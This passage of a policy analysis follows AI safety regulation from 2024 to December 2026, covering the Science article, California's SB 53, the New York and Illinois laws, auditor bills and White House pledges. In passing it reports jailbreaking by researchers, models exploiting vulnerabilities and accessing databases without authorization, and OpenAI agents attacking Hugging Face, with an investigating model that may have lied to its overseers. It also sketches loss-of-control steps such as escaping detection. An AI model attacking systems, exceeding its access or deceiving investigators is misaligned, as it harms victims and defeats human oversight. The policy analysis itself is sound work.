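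That is a reasonable answer, and the Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), a civil liberties group, gave a stronger one. It argued that voluntary promises are unstable because a company's incentives change, and it cited a report that Google had broken a 2023 promise to publish reports on its significant new models. It also said that companies test for the same danger in different ways, so outsiders can't easily compare their results. Both problems would remain even if companies were cooperative.

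Commenters also disagreed about compute thresholds. All who discussed them saw significant flaws, but some considered them necessary and others wanted the working group to reject them more firmly. The working group moved somewhat toward the critics. It strengthened its criticism of rules based only on training compute and advised using compute, if at all, as a low-effort first filter to find models that deserve a closer look. It noted, among other reasons, that better algorithms let developers build the same capabilities with less compute, and that training compute does not reflect how widely people use a model.

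Unlike the seventeen in 2024, the group also suggested alternatives. It advised matching the threshold to the rule's purpose. A rule against misuse might depend on how a model performs in tests of dangerous capabilities, and a rule about large-scale disruption on how many people use it. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, had praised the draft for recognizing that different policies need different criteria.

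The group acknowledged that the alternatives have a timing problem. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, but it has test results only after training and user numbers only after release. Neither could trigger a duty that applies during training, such as the shutdown requirement in SB 1047. This is a good reason to keep compute as a first filter.

In *Feedback on the Draft Report by Joint California Policy Working Group*, the AI Alliance asked why California needed any new AI rules, since existing laws cover many of the same areas. It also wanted more attention to the benefits of open models. The working group partly agreed about existing law, writing that agencies could often use their current powers to deal with harms that incident reports reveal. But an agency has to learn of a harm before it can use those powers, so having them is a weak argument against reporting rules.

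Other commenters said that the draft was behind on the evidence. The group added several paragraphs in response, and wrote that evidence on weapons and loss of control had grown since March. In May, for example, Anthropic had added safeguards to its Claude Opus 4 model because it could not rule out that the model needed them. The seventeen had wanted much stronger evidence than that for highly committal policy.

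### The article in Science

Science published the revised proposal on July 31, 2025. Its twenty authors were the original seventeen plus Chayes, Cuéllar and Singer from the California working group. In an interview for Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025), Bommasani said the aim was for policy to speed up the production of evidence, so that governments avoid "being paralyzed by the lack of high-quality evidence".

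The *Science* article took its summary of the risks from the International AI Safety Report. It listed six problems as already causing harm: scams, sexual images made without consent, child sexual abuse material, unreliable output, bias and privacy violations. It described the evidence as partial, though possibly increasing, for large-scale effects on jobs, AI-enabled hacking or biological attacks, and loss of control. SB 1047 had mainly targeted the dangers in this second group. The article treated disagreement among experts as a reason for policymakers to look for ways to get evidence faster, not as a reason for governments to leave those dangers alone, and it made six recommendations.

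The article in Science recommended that governments encourage developers to test models before release, with help from trusted outsiders such as the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. This would fill a gap in the California draft, which the Center for Democracy & Technology had criticized for leaving out risk assessments by outsiders before release. Such tests had already led Anthropic and OpenAI to raise their estimates of the biological risk from their models, but the Financial Times had reported that OpenAI was cutting the time it allowed for safety testing. The article therefore asked developers and testers to publish the conditions of each test, including whether the developer paid the testers and whether the testers were free to disclose bad results.

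They were firmer on information sharing, and asked governments to require major companies to disclose their safety practices and test results. They noted that under rules such as the EU's AI Act, safety information goes mostly to governments. They wanted more of it to be public, because journalists, academics and ordinary citizens are often the first to notice a harm.

The 2025 article in Science recommended that governments monitor what AI does after its release. It used as a model the incident database that the US cybersecurity agency runs under a 2022 law. The article acknowledged that AI had no precise standards yet for who must report, what counts as an incident or who should be told. The California report had been more specific on these points.

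To measure how easily criminals could misuse a model, outside researchers often have to "jailbreak" it, or trick it into ignoring its safeguards. This usually breaks the company's terms of service, so the company could ban or sue them. The authors recommended a safe harbor for researchers who follow agreed rules and report flaws responsibly, as US federal law already provides in cybersecurity. About 350 researchers and advocates had asked for one in 2024.

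The fifth recommendation was to favor interventions that are known to work, especially those outside the AI system. Someone who gets a dangerous recipe from a chatbot still needs materials, so governments can also regulate the companies that sell them. Better-secured software would help against hackers whether or not they use AI. This is probably the easiest recommendation to defend under uncertainty, because the measures would be worthwhile even if the marginal risk of AI were zero. They help less against loss of control, where there may be no supplier to regulate.

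Finally, the Science article recommended that governments help experts form a scientific consensus, including on what remains uncertain, through something like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose reports summarize climate science for governments. This recommendation carries some risk of delay, because a government that waited for consensus on AI would give anyone who benefits from delay a reason to keep disagreeing. The California working group had described how tobacco companies paid for research organizations that kept calling for more studies, which made the science look more controversial than it was.

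### What changed between 2024 and 2025

| Subject | September 2024 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence needed for strong laws | A "high evidentiary standard" | No standard given |
| Disclosure by developers | Would help, but the details need study | Governments should require it of major companies |
| Registry of capable models | Might improve transparency | Not mentioned |
| Compute thresholds | "No solid evidence behind these numbers" | Should not be relied on absolutely, and need a process for updates |
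| Safe harbor for outside researchers | Not mentioned | Recommended |
| Use of evidence-based policy to justify inaction | Not mentioned | Acknowledged, with tobacco and fossil fuels as examples |
| Blueprint | The main call to action, with four milestones | A short passage on future work, with no milestones |
| Authors' ties to companies | Not disclosed | Listed for eight of the twenty authors |

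The biggest change is that the article omits the sentence at the center of the 2024 proposal, about the high evidentiary standard for highly committal policy. It also omits the warning that followed, that significant legislation without a clear understanding of the risks might do more harm than good. These omissions make the article harder to quote against a transparency law. But Bommasani and colleagues did not say that they had changed their minds, and none of their six recommendations would stop a company from releasing a model, so someone who still believed the 2024 sentence could support all six. The article does not specify how much evidence would justify a ban like the one in SB 1047.

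The twenty authors addressed the charge that calls for evidence can excuse delay, writing that evidence-based policy had at times been "co-opted to justify inaction" or to promote bad outcomes for society. They cited Casper and colleagues for the bad outcomes and a different paper for the inaction, although delay was the critics' main worry. Their recommendations are a better response than the citation, because mandatory disclosure and independent research would reduce companies' control over what outsiders know.

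They also largely fixed the problem of undisclosed interests. The acknowledgments list the ties of Li, Stoica and Liang, three of the five authors whom Casper and colleagues had named. They do not list Joelle Pineau's position at Meta or Gaël Varoquaux's at :probabl, which is an omission if either still held that position in July 2025. They also include company ties that the critics had not mentioned. Sanjeev Arora worked part-time at Meta, Yejin Choi was a consultant to the chipmaker NVIDIA, Sanmi Koyejo had co-founded Virtue AI, and Song had founded Oasis Labs.

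The 2025 article only partly addresses the complaint about vagueness. Each recommendation is now an action for policymakers to take, whereas the 2024 call to action was addressed to researchers and policy experts. But most of the verbs are still vague. For example, the article recommends that governments "incentivize" testing and "catalyze" consensus, but doesn't specify how.

The 2025 article in Science dropped the four milestones. It kept the idea behind the blueprint and noted that fiscal, climate and disaster policy already use if-then protocols, but it left the matter to future work. The blueprint had been the most distinctive part of the 2024 proposal, and ten months later it still had no sample entry with a condition, a threshold and a response.

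## What governments and companies did, 2025 to 2026

The blueprint was not implemented, but California enacted another part of the program, disclosure by developers. On September 29, 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom signed SB 53, the first US law aimed at catastrophic risks from frontier models. It took effect in January 2026. New York and Illinois passed similar laws, and by December 2026 six companies had made voluntary promises to the White House.

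### From the California report to SB 53

In *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), the governor's office called the law "responsive to the recommendations in" the California report. Singer and Phillips-Robins noted in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (2025) that the law itself states that it draws on the report's principles. Singer was one of the report's two lead writers.

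Some of the proposal's ideas appeared in a California legislative analysis in July 2025. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) begins with the evidence dilemma and quotes the California report's advice to center policy on marginal risk. The committee used that advice to defend the bill's short list of dangers. It argued that a search engine might direct someone to information about deadly pathogens, whereas a frontier model can guide a user through making one.

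The influence of "A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy" itself is harder to show. The committee credited the California report, and legislators could also have taken disclosure rules from SB 1047, which had many. The documents establish that five of the paper's seventeen authors worked on the California report and that the report shaped the law.

### What SB 53 requires

Most of the law applies only to companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same compute figure as in SB 1047. The committee added the revenue test, at first $100 million, in response to the California report's criticism of compute thresholds. The test exempts small companies, but it doesn't extend the law to dangerous models trained with little compute. Singer and Phillips-Robins gave the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models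 fell below the compute threshold even though US government tests had found them far easier to hijack and jailbreak than similar American models.

A covered company must publish a safety framework that explains how it tests for catastrophic risk, what protections it uses, how it would respond to an incident and how it secures its models. Catastrophic risk means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from causes such as biological weapons, autonomous cyberattacks or loss of control. The law sets no standard for the framework, but the company must follow what it publishes. The company can revise the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

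With each new model, the company must also publish the results of its risk assessments and explain the role of outside testers. This is more public than the EU's system, according to *What They Are Saying* from Senator Wiener's office, and closer to what the article in Science recommended.

Companies report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or sooner if lives are in immediate danger. An incident counts only if it causes death, injury or catastrophic harm, or if a model deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The July draft had also covered any loss of control that damaged property.

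The whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of such incidents. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a substantial danger to the public, but they don't need to show that it broke a law, a requirement the California report had suggested relaxing. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company covered.

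In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a long guide to implementing SB 53. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues presented the law as a way to ease the evidence dilemma. Companies hold most of the expertise, so they design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check their claims. Three people who co-wrote the Science article worked on the guide. Singer was lead writer, Cuéllar was in the writing group and Song was an adviser. Unlike the 2024 proposal, the guide discloses its contributors' new employers. Cuéllar had moved to Anthropic, which SB 53 regulates, and another contributor had moved to the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports.

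Verification is the weaker half of the arrangement. The July amendments would have required annual outside audits from 2030, but the legislature removed that requirement before passing the bill. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues acknowledged that California still needs to strengthen its ability to evaluate models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

### New York, Illinois and the outside auditors

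New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, resembles SB 53 but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. The Carnegie guide credits SB 53 with inspiring the laws in New York and Illinois. For New York that can be only partly true, because its legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53. California's example may have influenced the later changes to the act. The version the legislature passed set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. The final law reduced that maximum to $1 million, as the news site The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California's maximum fine is also $1 million per violation.

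*Toward a Federal Framework*, by the think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies, compared nine frameworks, including six state bills, the EU's code of practice and a proposal by Anthropic. All nine would have developers write and publish a safety framework, assess their models' risks and reduce them. The bills that became law were the modest ones that mirrored what companies already did. These laws differ on outside evaluators. New York, like California before it, dropped a requirement to use them, while Illinois kept one in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. The Illinois law will require large developers to get an independent audit every year, starting in 2028 according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

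That September, Newsom signed two California bills about AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). Under SB 813, the state will certify independent organizations to assess AI models. AB 1405 sets up a registry of AI auditors by January 2029 and bars anyone not on it from doing audits that state law requires. Neither bill requires developers to hire an auditor. Senator McNerney, who wrote SB 813, said in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* that the bill put into law "one of the primary recommendations" of the governor's panel, the California working group.

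The federal government relied on promises from companies. On December 3, 2026, the White House announced that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. They also promised to have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, pointed out that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish. A company could therefore meet the December deadline for hiring auditors by signing a contract.

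### Which of the six recommendations have legal force

| Recommendation in Science | Position under US state law, December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Testing before release | Partly binding. SB 53 makes companies describe their tests and follow their own plans, but it prescribes no tests |
| Disclosure of safety information | Binding in California, and in New York and Illinois from January 2027 |
| Monitoring after release | Partly binding. SB 53 requires reports of only the most serious incidents |
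| Safe harbor for outside researchers | Not in SB 53 |
| Protections outside the AI system | Not in SB 53 or the RAISE Act, which put duties only on developers |
| Help in forming a scientific consensus | Not in SB 53 |

A company can meet most of the binding duties by writing documents about itself. SB 53 leaves out the safe harbor, which would have let outsiders produce evidence that no company controls. This is a serious gap by the California report's own reasoning. In a passage the Assembly committee quoted, Bommasani and colleagues called developers alone "simply inadequate at fully understanding the technology". They wanted outsiders involved because outsiders are far more numerous, have more varied backgrounds and are independent.

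### Objections from both sides

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that SB 53 requires disclosure but does not require anyone to reduce risk. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, the group wrote that the law does not require a company to act even if it finds a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already in use. A company could comply by publishing a framework that says it does essentially nothing. The group also complained that the law provides no systematic way to check compliance and no emergency powers. It quoted Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough".

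Outside audits would address only part of this. Under the July draft of SB 53, the auditor would have checked whether a company followed its own plan, so a company with a weak plan could have passed. The group also complains that the law is hard to update, but this applies mainly to a federal version. California's Department of Technology recommends changes every year, and the state's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year, whereas Congress can take years to amend a law. California's law could still have been easier to update. The final bill dropped a provision that would have let the attorney general change the rules without new legislation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

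Singer, Ziosi and colleagues described SB 53 as "a critical first step" that would produce evidence for later policies. That is a good answer to anyone who thinks California should have set detailed safety standards in 2025, but it doesn't deal well with the case the advocacy group described, in which a company's own assessment finds a catastrophic risk. The evidence would already exist, and the law still wouldn't require a response beyond what the company had promised.

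The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed the two auditing bills of 2026. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), it argued that California was creating its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing, which could leave companies with conflicting rules. SB 53 partly avoids this problem for incident reports, because the state can accept a report made under an equivalent federal rule. CSIS replied more broadly that states were testing approaches Congress could adopt, so their laws might speed up a national standard.

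Industry was divided, however. OpenAI supported both auditing bills and asked Congress for "mandatory, capability-based" safety requirements. Meta, which had fought SB 1047, called SB 53 "a positive step", according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*.

In September 2026, the think tank behind the Center for Data Innovation's *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress* published a broader argument by Daniel Castro, responding to calls for a pause. These included a warning from Anthropic's head of alignment science, who put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade above 10%. Castro wrote that such an estimate has no empirical basis. He argued that AI would have to become far more capable, acquire goals that conflict with ours, gain resources, escape detection and then overcome every remaining obstacle, and that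 researchers had demonstrated only parts of this sequence.

Narayanan and Kapoor had made much the same objection to extinction estimates in 2024, and it is reasonable. Castro's comparison with the fear that a particle collider would create a black hole is weaker, because physicists could check that fear against a well-tested theory. His argument also does little to weaken the case for SB 53, because he favored testing, monitoring and accountability for measurable risks, and disclosure would help with all three.

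### Who brings evidence to federal regulators

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, the study of public comments that found that businesses cite fewer sources than universities, also shows what kind of evidence reaches federal agencies. Tran and colleagues started with 13,698 comments to ten agencies. They dropped 10,452 that were shorter than two pages, most of them from individuals, then removed duplicates, mass campaigns and unreadable files, which left 2,664.

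The researchers' language model found 81% to 90% of the citations, depending on the type, in comments they had labeled by hand. A typical business comment cited about four sources. Businesses cited research articles 83% less often than websites.

Preprints, which are papers that have not yet been peer reviewed, made up 42% of the citations to research articles. Of the 921 different preprints cited, 401 later appeared in a peer-reviewed publication. A standard that admitted only peer-reviewed evidence would therefore exclude much of the research that commenters bring to regulators, including some that later passes peer review.

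The researchers had expected businesses to cite their own work more than other commenters did, but found no reliable difference. Just 38 organizations of several kinds, out of 779 commenters, did 55% of the self-citing.

The study included only requests for comment that led to a published government response, so it can't show how often agencies ask for evidence and then do nothing. It also doesn't measure whether the evidence changed anyone's mind. Tran and colleagues cite earlier work on 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

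### Two tests of the if-then idea

In July 2025, the article in Science listed AI-enabled hacking among the risks for which there was only partial evidence. By November 2026, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues wrote that models had exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorized access to outside databases. A blueprint that set out which responses should follow which conditions would have been useful in the months between.

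In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its model Mythos, which could reportedly find thousands of vulnerabilities in major operating systems without human help. Two months after Anthropic had to make that decision, the research group Epoch AI examined the model's marginal risk, or how much it added, in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Epoch AI found a real jump in the ability to exploit vulnerabilities, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them.

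The federal government improvised its policy. According to CSIS, the White House first considered requiring a review of the most capable models before release. White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett spoke of releasing them only "after they've been proven safe". The June order set up a voluntary scheme instead. On June 12 the government issued an export control directive that blocked people without US citizenship from using Mythos or Fable, a related model. Anthropic had launched Fable for general use, with added safeguards, three days earlier.

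The government thus considered or adopted three different policies in about two months. A response agreed in advance might have spared Anthropic and its users some confusion, but only if the people drafting it had foreseen a model like Mythos. CSIS judged that existing voluntary frameworks "were not designed to anticipate" the threshold Mythos crossed. SB 53 was already in force, but it gave California no power to hold the model back unless Anthropic's own framework required that.

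In the other incident, which had happened by July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI attacked a real company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated using about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). Investigators used an OpenAI model to read the records of about 1,200 agents, which had exchanged more than 70,000 messages. A version of that model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had lied to them. The work took six days instead of the planned two.

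The companies that SB 53 covers can afford inquiries like this, since $400,000 is less than 0.1% of annual revenue for even the smallest of them. Making an inquiry independent is harder, because OpenAI was the subject of this one and also supplied the money and the main tool. A response agreed in advance could have specified an investigator and a separate source of funds.

SB 53 might not have required a report of this incident. As Singer and Phillips-Robins describe the final law, an attack that injures nobody and stays below the catastrophic threshold has to be reported only if the model deceived its developer in a way that materially raised catastrophic risk. The July 2025 draft would have covered a loss of control that damaged property, which might have included an incident like this one, but legislators narrowed the definition. Newsom cited "recent incidents" when he signed the auditing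 bills in September 2026, but the state has until 2028 to certify its first independent organizations.

Two existing arrangements resemble parts of the blueprint. One is the company framework under SB 53. If a company commits in its framework to add a certain protection when a model reaches a certain capability, California can fine it for breaking that commitment, which gives Karnofsky's if-then commitments some legal backing. But the company chooses both the condition and the response, and it can change them. The July amendments would have required companies to tell the attorney general the first time a model crossed certain thresholds, but Singer and Phillips-Robins list no such requirement in the final law.

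The other is the EU's panel of 60 independent scientific experts, which began work under the AI Act in June 2026. If the panel finds that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can issue an alert, and the European Commission can then use its powers to investigate. This resembles an entry in the blueprint because it ties a response to a condition and names who acts. The threshold is the experts' judgment rather than a test score, and the response is an investigation, which people who disagree about the risk can accept more easily than a ban. The White House accord has deadlines but no such conditions. Its six companies promised to hire auditors by December 31 regardless of their models' capabilities, and the published commitments don't specify what happens if an auditor finds something dangerous.
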